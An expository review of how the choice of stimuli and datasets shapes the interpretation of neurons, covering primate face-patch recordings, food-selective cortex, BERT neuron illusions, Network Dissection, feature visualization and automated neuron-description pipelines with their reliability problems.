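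Response timing is better evidence against that explanation. Shi and colleagues refitted the axes in 20-millisecond windows. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after an image appeared, the face axes pointed in roughly the same direction as the object axes. At about 100 milliseconds, tuning to faces reversed along the two main dimensions of feature space in 62% of cells in ML. The same happened slightly later in 57% of cells in AM, a face patch further forward. The object axes stayed much the same throughout. The face images were identical in both windows, so a fixed function can't produce this reversal.

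The reversal also depended on the image being a face, and a strong response alone does not explain it. The 100 most effective non-face images evoked responses 29% stronger on average than the 100 least effective faces, yet only the faces triggered the reversal. Pictures of animal bodies without faces did not trigger it, even though they could drive the cells more strongly than some faces did.

After the change, cells became tuned to finer differences between faces, such as the distance between the eyes. Shi and colleagues reconstructed the faces from the recordings, and with enough cells, the later responses gave more accurate results than the early ones. A decoder trained on early responses failed completely on later ones. This is strong evidence for a face-specific code, because the cells first respond to the same features in all images and then switch to different ones only when the image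 is a face.

Showing only objects would have revealed a stable axis pointing towards faces, as expected from a general-purpose code. Showing only faces would have revealed the change in tuning, but not whether tuning also changes for other images or whether the early tuning matches the tuning to objects. Even with both sets, averaging over the whole response would have blended the two phases. Shi and colleagues point out that Vinken and colleagues compared faces with objects but did not analyze how tuning changes over time.

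Illusory faces triggered a weaker change than real human or monkey faces. Sharma and colleagues' results may therefore describe the early, general code better than the later one.

The reversal may be less common among the face-patch neurons that Shi and colleagues left out of their main analyses. They kept only face-selective cells whose responses the axes could predict, which in one monkey's ML meant 151 of 563 recorded units. Shi and colleagues interpret the reversal as a move from detecting a face to telling faces apart. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort suggests that it could instead reflect a change in perceptual organization or conscious experience.

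### Categories in the human brain

Studies of people usually rely on fMRI, which pools the activity of many neurons at each point in the brain. To find a face region, researchers typically look for places that respond more to faces than to a few other categories. Critics argue that the resulting map partly reflects which categories researchers chose to test, since they can't find a region for a category they never tested.

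A recent dispute concerns food-selective neurons. In 2022, MIT News reported that researchers had found a population of them by analyzing a public database of brain responses to 10,000 images. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, explain that the original analysis used an algorithm to split the responses into a few components, without starting from a list of categories. One component closely tracked how prominent food was in each image.

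With this method, experimenters don't choose a category in advance, but the result still depends on which images they use. Fang and colleagues note that the first three papers to report food-selective regions all used the same dataset. If the food in it tends to be more colourful or easier to pick up than the other objects, a region that responds to colour or graspability will look selective for food. The apple example has the same problem, because colour and ripeness vary together.

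In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024) tested the role of graspability by comparing responses to graspable foods and to tools. The responses were similar in strength, pattern and location, so the apparent preference for food may partly reflect what people can do with it. *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex* also reports partial overlap between food-selective and tool-selective regions. Visual clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour contributed to the responses in one of two food-selective areas.

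Evidence from monkeys supports a food category. *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* reports three food-selective regions in IT, found by comparing images of food with corresponding non-food images in four macaques. If the non-food images did not closely match the food in colour, shape and graspability, these regions may be responding to those properties rather than to food itself.

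The case for face regions is much stronger, partly because they also appear with broader stimulus sets. In *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, experimenters showed monkeys 700 photographs of varied scenes, most without a prominent face. Recording sites in the face patches of four monkeys still responded most strongly to prominent faces. Their average d′ ranged from 1.46 to 3.71, compared with 0.15 for sites in V1 of a fifth monkey.

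van Dyck and Dobs (2026), in *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex*, analyzed fMRI responses from three people who viewed images from hundreds of object categories. They confirmed strong selectivity for faces, bodies and scenes, and also found selectivities that nobody had reported before. The familiar list of categories was therefore incomplete, as the critics would expect, but its best-known entries did not depend on a narrow choice of images. Mostly semantic properties explained which categories the human brain responded to selectively, whereas mostly visual properties explained selectivity in artificial networks.

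Experiments that intervene on the brain provide good evidence that it uses face areas to perceive faces, even though a paper bag in the right place can make cells in those areas fire. Yovel (2024) describes activity in face areas as causally linked to face perception. According to The Transmitter, stimulating face-selective areas distorts how people and monkeys see faces but not how they see other objects.

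## How datasets act as stimulus sets for artificial networks

Researchers can test an artificial network on millions of inputs, so they rarely pick stimuli one at a time as physiologists do. They usually take a dataset that someone assembled for another purpose, run it through the network and record each unit's activation on every input. Then they sort the inputs by activation and read the ten or twenty at the top. If f is the unit and S is the dataset, the first entry on this list is

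x* = argmax_{x ∈ S} f(x),

the member of S with the highest activation.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of language models, lists the stimulus set beside each result. One page shows a sparse autoencoder feature from a small model, Pythia-70M, with the description "numerical values and percentages". The examples come from 32,768 passages of 128 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), taken from a version of the Pile, a large text collection, without its copyrighted parts. By the rule of three, a pattern that appears in none of these passages could still occur in as many as one of every 11,000 similar ones. If a feature depends on something 200 tokens earlier, that dependence can't appear in a 128-token passage. A feature for the dialogue in modern novels may have few good examples in uncopyrighted text.

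### One neuron in four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure to one network, the language model BERT, which Google released in 2018. They gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces at a marker in front of the sentence, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

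Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each set of sentences alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus the sentences came from but not how the researchers had selected them. Some sets were the top ten sentences for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction (a weighted sum of the 768 neurons with random weights), and some were ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set.

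| Sets of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random directions are the important control because nobody expects a random mixture of neurons to stand for a concept. Their top ten sentences shared a pattern as often as a neuron's did. A clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has any special role.

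The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the corpora. This average seems to rest on few cases, since the published counts for the separate corpora add up to 25 sets. Only five of those sets came from Quora, so at most five neurons could have been annotated in all four corpora. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, apart from an informal look at two earlier layers.

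Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together in its 768-dimensional space, and each corpus occupies its own part of that space. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its position. Consider a two-dimensional example in which a neuron's activation is the horizontal coordinate. Quora has a cluster of song questions at (3, 4) and a cluster of physics questions at (1, 5), while Wikipedia has a cluster of dated events at (3, −4) and a cluster of biology at (1, −5). The sentences that activate the neuron most are then all about songs in Quora and all about dated events in Wikipedia. The song and dated-event clusters both have an activation of 3, though they lie 8 units apart and share only their horizontal position. The pattern in each corpus comes from whichever cluster lies furthest along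 the neuron's direction.

Their measurements support this account. In top-ten lists where annotators had found a pattern, the sentences tended to be about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in the whole corpus. This was less true of lists without a pattern. The most isolated 1% of Quora sentences also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most isolated 10%, so outliers can't be the whole cause.

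In 38% of the comparisons between two corpora, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped. In the other 62%, all ten activations from one corpus were higher than all ten from the other. A physiologist would treat the corpus with the higher activations as the better guide to the neuron's preferred stimulus, so the different names given to a neuron were not always equally well supported. Some of the patterns may also have been imaginary, since the number that annotators reported per list ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 on average, depending on the annotator.

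Some relationships between BERT's neurons and individual words do hold across very different kinds of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences in each of four corpora into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Random orderings would pass this test in one corpus 1.7% of the time, and in all four about once in 13 million. They tested 915 common words against all 768 neurons, and 1.9% of the pairs passed in all four corpora, which is more than 13,000 pairs where chance would produce none. The words that passed most often included "can", "is" and "was". Nobody would find these relationships by reading ten sentences, because almost any ten sentences contain such words.

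### Newer models and other stimulus sets

Researchers still usually start with corpus examples when they interpret sparse autoencoder features. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 100 features of Gemma 2 with a stimulus set that requires less compute. They inserted each token of the model's vocabulary into a short template and recorded which tokens activated each feature. This covers rare tokens that a corpus might lack, but initially leaves out almost all context.

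They scored each description by whether new inputs that fit it activate the feature and similar inputs just outside it do not. Descriptions based on corpus examples scored 82.1%, and those based on single tokens scored 72.7%. After an AI agent revised the descriptions using further tests, they scored 91.4% and 88.5%. Two very different starting sets therefore led to descriptions of almost equal quality by this measure.

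A language model writes the test inputs from the description itself, so the measure can miss other inputs that activate the neuron. Suppose the description of neuron 221 is "questions about the meaning of songs". If questions about songs activate the neuron and questions about paintings do not, the description would score well. It would score well even if the neuron also responded to sentences that begin with a date, because the test inputs would not include any.

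Researchers can rely less on a corpus by reading the network's weights. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a method that uses only a short "calibration text" to estimate how certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, summarize the surrounding words. It then uses the weights to identify neurons that depend on that summary, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. A researcher who ranked examples from an entirely American corpus would have been unlikely to notice this distinction, whereas the method can find a neuron that never activated on the calibration text.

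Experiments that intervene on a unit also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example from a task in which a language model must work out which of two named people receives something. Switching off one autoencoder feature changed the model's average performance, so the feature seemed to matter for the task, but its activations showed that it was involved only when the names came in one particular order. If switching off a feature lowers the average score by 1 point, the score may have dropped by 1 point on every prompt, or by 2 points on half of them and not at all on the rest.

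### Choosing a name from a labelled list

The experiments on BERT relied on people to notice patterns. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this step for image networks by comparing each unit with a fixed list of labelled concepts. Their dataset, Broden, marks which pixels in each image belong to objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. The procedure has three steps:

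1. Record the unit's activation at every location in every image, and keep only the strongest 0.5%. The kept locations form a mask M.
2. For each concept c, take the set L_c of all pixels that carry its label, and compute the *intersection over union*, IoU = |M ∩ L_c| / |M ∪ L_c|. This is the area that the mask and the label share, divided by the area that either covers.
3. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

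Suppose a unit responds to wheels, and its mask covers 100 pixels. The label "wheel" covers 120 pixels, 90 of them in the mask, so its IoU is 90/130, or 0.69. The label "car" covers 400 pixels, including the whole mask, so its IoU is 100/400, or 0.25. If the dataset includes both labels, the unit counts as a wheel detector. If nobody labelled wheels, the same unit with the same recordings counts as a car detector, with a score far above the threshold.

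In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) explained the same network with different labelled datasets and got very different explanations. A longer list of concepts reduces the risk that the right one is missing, but participants in their study could not make practical use of explanations with more than about 32 concepts.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that a version of Network Dissection did poorly on late layers of two networks trained to recognize the classes in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The correlation between the chosen concept and a neuron's activation averaged 0.12 in the first network and 0.03 in the second, while the best single-concept method reached 0.24 and 0.30. They suggest that Broden lacks the animal species that late neurons in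 these networks distinguish. They expect Network Dissection to do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to recognize places, because Broden covers those concepts well. The comparison also puts Network Dissection at a disadvantage in the second network, where each neuron gives only one number per image and so has no map of locations to compare with labelled pixels.

### What the top of the range leaves out

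People and programs that name units usually look only at each unit's strongest activations. Suppose a network processes 50,000 photographs, and a unit's activation is 10 for each of 50 huskies, 3 for each of 2,950 other dogs, and 0 for everything else. The label "husky" fits all of the top 50 photographs, but across the whole set its correlation with the unit's activation is only 0.40, compared with 0.96 for "dog". Huskies account for only 5% of the unit's total activation.

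Earlier studies typically asked people how well a description fits the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this can't show whether the description also fits images that activate the unit more weakly, or whether other images that match the description activate the unit at all. They instead measured the correlation between the unit's activation and the description's fit across all images. Having three people label every image for one description would have cost about $600, so they showed raters mainly the images likely to affect the result and corrected for this selection when calculating the correlation. Evaluating 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions this way cost $720 in total.

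Of the five methods tested, Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19. It picks a concept from a fixed list, and it was the only method designed to match the whole range of activations. Two methods that use a language model to write a free description, mostly from top-activating images, averaged about 0.12. Their descriptions tended to be too specific, like "husky" in the example, and varied more in quality.

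A correlation of 0.19 accounts for about 4% of the variation in activation. Raters got about 13% of labels wrong, which lowers the measured correlations, and a concept that is either present or absent can't track graded activations perfectly. In an automated version of the test, descriptions that combine several concepts with weights, such as "2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat", raised the average correlation to 0.35 in one of the networks, which still left most of the variation unexplained.

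Weak activations of sparse autoencoder features also carry some meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) reports tests in which people saw texts that activate a feature, along with an "intruder" that doesn't, and tried to pick the intruder. They were right 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the highest tenths of the activation range. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% even with weakly activating examples. When the intruder was a text that activates the same feature to a slightly different degree, accuracy was close to chance. A feature's examples seem to change gradually from strong to weak, so any cut-off between "top" and "other" activations is somewhat arbitrary.

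### Photographs and optimized images

Researchers can also search for stimuli that no dataset contains. *Feature visualization* does this with the same pixel-by-pixel search that physiologists run on digital twins. Without further constraints, the result often looks like noise to people, so researchers usually favour smooth images or images that keep their effect when shifted slightly. These constraints limit what the search can find, much as a generator does.

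In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested whether optimized images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw reference images for a unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images as references and 92% with top-activating photographs, against 50% for guessing. With only one reference image, accuracy was 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs.

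Photographs had an advantage in this test because participants were predicting responses to other photographs. If a unit also responds to a pattern that photographs rarely contain, an optimized image might reveal the pattern, but knowing about it wouldn't improve participants' scores. The experiment shows that top-activating photographs are the better guide to how a unit responds to photographs, which is what most users of these networks want to know.

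In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built circuits into a network that made feature visualization produce arbitrary pictures, while the network's behaviour on photographs stayed the same. This is possible because optimized images differ so much from photographs that a circuit can respond differently to the two. They found that ordinary networks, which aren't built with such circuits, also process optimized images very differently from photographs. They also proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very restricted class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. An optimized image still shows that a unit can respond strongly to a certain pattern, but we need other evidence to show that the same pattern drives the unit in photographs.

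Later studies reach different conclusions about whether newer image networks are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a similar prediction task and found that neither larger models nor larger training sets improved interpretability. None of the newer models they tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reported that ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. These results may be compatible, because the first study measured how well participants predicted activations from a few images, while the second relied on researchers' judgment after studying the neurons closely.

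### Curve detectors

The best-supported description of an artificial neuron probably comes from *Curve Detectors* (2020), an earlier study of InceptionV1 by Cammarata and colleagues. They examined ten neurons in an early layer that seemed to respond to curved lines, each at a different orientation, and tested this description using several methods with different weaknesses.

Feature visualization produced curves. The top-activating photographs also contained curves, but on otherwise unrelated objects, so the neurons were unlikely to be detecting the objects. The researchers also looked at photographs from the rest of the activation range, and those that produced weaker responses included imperfect curves and other edges. They then drew artificial curves and varied the orientation and radius separately, as a physiologist would with bars in V1. Each neuron had a smooth tuning curve with a peak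 at its own orientation. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's response faded and the neuron tuned to the next orientation began to respond.

The weights provided evidence that does not depend on any stimulus set. Each curve detector is excited by earlier units that detect short lines along the curve and inhibited by units that detect lines at conflicting angles. The researchers set weights by hand to follow this pattern, and the resulting artificial neurons also detected curves. Some small weights remain unexplained, so the detectors may have other, minor triggers.

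Curves are an unusually favourable case because an experimenter can draw one from a few numbers and vary each number independently, and because the circuit is only a few layers from the pixels. If a neuron responds to song titles, no experimenter can test it on every possible title.

### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

For several years most researchers regarded curve detectors as exceptions. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because so many are polysemantic. The best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

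Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this view is mostly wrong. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms,

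a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where x is the input to the layer, and g and u are two lists of weights. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The first term, the *gate*, therefore determines whether the neuron responds, and the second determines the sign. If w is the neuron's output direction, the neuron adds a × w to the network's running total, so a strong negative activation has as much effect as a strong positive one, but in the opposite direction. A cortical neuron, by contrast, can't fire below zero. An experimenter who sorts activations from highest to lowest and reads the top of the list will never see the negative pole.

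Separating the poles removes some apparent confusion, but it also means counting poles instead of neurons. A neuron that responds to song titles when positive and to tax law when negative has two clean poles but two unrelated functions. If 90% of poles are clean, meaning they have one main function, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have two clean poles, and many of those neurons will still have two functions.

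Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% also depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He argues that weak activations mostly add related topics like these. Among strong activations, in small samples he examined more closely, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. These figures depend largely on what counts as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final top-activating examples could reasonably call these unrelated.

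Older estimates were much lower. Cammarata says a 2023 project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That project used different models, tools and criteria, so the increase from 1.7% to 90% does not measure how much neurons themselves have changed.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides more systematic evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its claims mainly concern activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where neurons have most of their influence. To justify this focus, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that weak activations matter little on average, but an average could still hide large effects on rare inputs, as it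 did with the feature that mattered for only one order of names.

They also used AI agents to describe the neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, like testing a face cell against chairs. Agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This supports the descriptions and shows that even the top example in such a large corpus may be far from a neuron's preferred stimulus.

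Four days after the study appeared, testingthewaters (2026) asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which prompts and documents these conclusions came from. The post suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense text, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Researchers want to explain models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and ordinary text may contain few of the inputs that cause it.

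inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error, but a larger number of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Each neuron might be easy to describe even so, but a complete account of one prediction would involve more descriptions than anyone could read.

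Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. An expert's neurons therefore respond only to tokens that the router has selected. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that the neurons looked unusually selective when measured on those tokens. They looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead, so much of the selectivity came from the sorting. This may matter less in the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives.

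In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap describe neurons by what they add to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for prompts about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes two unrelated topics, and an automated description of those inputs did not mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so a list of its highest activations would omit all the important ones.

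In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron has only one meaning, because a neuron that contributes one concept in texts about music and another in texts about war would pass their test every time. Neuron 221 in BERT looked like such a neuron.

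## How automated interpretability turns activations into sentences

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward layers. A researcher who spent five minutes studying each one would need about 13 years of full-time work. In automated interpretability, researchers give this job to another language model.

### The first pipeline

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all of these neurons. Their procedure had four steps:

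1. Run about 60,000 short excerpts of text through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts that activated a neuron most, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description. In this role GPT-4 is the *explainer*.
3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, along with ten excerpts, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token without seeing the real values. Five of the ten excerpts activate the neuron strongly and five are random. In this role GPT-4 is the *scorer*.
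4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the description's score.

Scoring improves on the older practice of reading ten examples and naming whatever they share, because a wrong description can fail the test, and most descriptions did. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. More capable explainers got higher scores, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. OpenAI also warned that even a high-scoring description might fail on unusual text, because it only describes a correlation in the text the researchers used.

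### Newer ways to write and score descriptions

Predicting a number for every token is hard, so many researchers now use *detection scoring*. The scorer reads the description and a whole passage, and decides whether the passage activates the unit. Less exact descriptions can score well on this task. If a unit fires on the word "until" in recipes, the description "cooking" may be enough to pick out the right passages. *Fuzzing* also tests location, by marking words in a passage and asking the scorer whether they are the ones that activate the unit.

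*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys these methods and two changes to the descriptions themselves. The first, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), is to also give the explainer evidence about how a unit affects the model's output. This could help with the neuron that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, since a description of its inputs did not mention the name. To test such a description, a researcher can amplify the unit and check whether the model's text changes as predicted. The second change comes from PRISM (Kopf and colleagues, 2025), which writes several descriptions for one unit. Neuron 221 in BERT, which seemed to respond to song questions, dated events and objects taken from pockets, would need at least three.

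The explainer's task is easier if it receives one pattern at a time. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore sort a feature's activating texts by which earlier parts of the network made the feature fire. The explainer describes each group separately, then combines the descriptions. This can separate texts that look similar but activate the feature for different reasons. For features that respond to particular words whatever the context, they also use the network's weights to list words that should activate the feature, then run each word through the network and keep those that do. This second method needs neither a dataset nor an explainer.

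Scores from these pipelines turn out to be unreliable for individual features. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability with the *intraclass correlation*,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance due to stable differences between features and σ²_within is the variance in the same feature's score from one run to another. If the ICC is 1, every feature keeps its score. If it is 0, a feature's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next.

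Rewording the descriptions made little difference to detection scores or to the token-by-token scores that Bills and colleagues used, with ICCs between 0.82 and 0.93. Drawing a new random sample of examples lowered the ICC to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection in the two models, and to about zero for token-by-token prediction. The ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as often as expected by chance. The average score over all features stayed fairly steady, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

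Averaging several samples can make the scores more reliable. The mean of k samples has a reliability of k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC), so averaging ten samples would raise reliability from 0.18 to about 0.69. If the ICC is zero, averaging has no effect on reliability. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder, but the type of autoencoder explained at most 11% of the variation in scores.

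### Four sources of error

Write f(x) for the unit's activation on input x, S for the inputs used in the test, and L for the set of descriptions that the explainer can produce. After reading a description d, the scorer predicts an activation m(d, x). At best, the pipeline returns

d̂ = argmax_{d ∈ L} corr_{x ∈ S}[f(x), m(d, x)],

the description in L with the highest score. In practice, the explainer proposes only one or a few descriptions, so it may miss the best one. A correct description can also lose because it lies outside L or because the scorer does not understand it.

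Now let T be all the inputs that the claim is about. Let e(d) be the average squared error that a perfect reader of d would make over T, and e_m(d) the error that the actual scorer makes. If d_T is the description in L with the lowest error on T, and d_S is the one a perfect reader would find best on S, then

e_m(d̂) = e(d_T) + [e(d_S) − e(d_T)] + [e(d̂) − e(d_S)] + [e_m(d̂) − e(d̂)].

The first term is the error that remains because no description in L fits the unit exactly. The second is the error added by testing on S, which may not have exposed the feature. The third is the error added when the explainer fails to find the best description for S, and the fourth is the error added when the scorer misapplies the description. Either of the last two can be negative if a mistake reduces the total error.

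A description can score highly even when these errors are large. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello". Suppose "Hello Tom" appears in 10 of 1,000 texts, and another 40 contain "Tom" without "Hello". The description "the name Tom" is wrong about those 40, and its correlation with the feature over all 1,000 texts is only 0.44. But if the test uses five top-activating texts and five random ones, there is a 0.96^5 = 82% chance that the random texts include no counterexample and the description gets a perfect score.

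In this case the explainer is at fault, because the collection contained the evidence for a better description. The same perfect score could arise in three other ways:

- Every "Tom" in the collection follows "Hello", so the stimuli never expose the dependence.
- "Tom" activates the feature only when a weighted sum of several hundred earlier words is high enough, so no short description fits.
- The explainer correctly writes "Tom after Hello", but the scorer ignores the last two words and predicts an activation for every "Tom".

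Each problem needs a different remedy, such as collecting new texts, allowing longer descriptions, asking the explainer for more candidates or trying another scorer. A researcher can't tell from the score alone which remedy to choose.

Overly broad descriptions seem to be common. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* used language models to turn some of the descriptions into search patterns that a computer can apply exactly. About half of the features had near-perfect descriptions, while the other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees, also covering text that did not activate the feature.

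### Features that resist words

A feature may fit no description in L because no familiar word or phrase names it yet, even though people can recognize the pattern after seeing examples. OpenAI listed concepts without words among the limits of its method. Coining a word may solve this, and *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes teaching a model new words for this purpose.

Another possibility is that the description is too long or too precise for a reader to apply. "A curve at 37°" describes a unit's preference exactly, but most readers can't tell 37° from 40° by eye. Other units may need a list of hundreds of weighted conditions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible ten-word descriptions. A unit can be active or silent across 1,000 inputs in 2^1000, or about 10^301, ways, so almost none of these patterns has an exact ten-word description. But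 networks don't learn patterns at random, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how often this happens in practice.

Finally, people may be unable to perceive the feature. An image network can respond to a change in the pixels too faint for anyone to notice. Naming the change would not help, because readers still couldn't tell which images contain it.

A sorting test can help tell these cases apart. The experimenter shows people examples labelled by whether they activate the unit, without describing the feature, and asks them to sort new ones. If they succeed, the feature probably lacks only a name. If they need a ruler or a long checklist, the difficulty is that a description must be precise or long. If they can't see a difference even between labelled examples placed side by side, they may be unable to perceive the feature, or they may have seen too few examples.

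### How accurate are confident descriptions?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all scoring at least 0.8. For each, they had another language model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fit the description.

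Only 64% of the words that fit a description activated the neuron it described, and 50% of the words that activated the neuron fit the description. One neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", fired in sentences about Wednesday and Philadelphia but not in one about Thursday. The descriptions still contained information, since randomly chosen neurons almost never matched them.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues mainly wanted to describe strong activations. Some of the errors may therefore come from weak responses that the descriptions were not meant to cover. But a 64% success rate on words chosen to fit the description is poor for neurons that GPT-4 had rated as well explained. Within this group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate, but this is limited evidence against the score because all the scores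 lay between 0.8 and 1.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". One description, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a language with exact rules, such as a programming language.

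Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. Suppose a description says that a neuron represents years. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replaces the neuron's activation with the value it has when the prompt mentions 2000. If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. The team ran such tests on groups of neurons, with tasks such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

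On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though descriptions that mentioned numbers did better. Neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. The layers therefore contained usable information, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor guide to where it was. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, which suggests a neuron may be too small a unit for this test.

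These results are for GPT-4, and current explainers are much more capable. A better explainer can make fewer errors in interpreting its examples, but it can't identify a dependence that none of them reveals.

### Where the process fails

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the sources of failure in a more recent pipeline. They studied all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Gemma 2. Each feature had descriptions from three language models and 20 activating examples chosen from across its activation range. Three experts each judged about a hundred features in detail, using an interactive system to compare the examples with the descriptions and sort the features into five categories. A classifier trained on those judgments sorted the rest.

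| Category | Meaning | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The descriptions match the examples | 45–51% |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | 43–46% |
| Missed syntax or missed context | The examples share a pattern that the descriptions omit | 5–9% |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Less than 1% |

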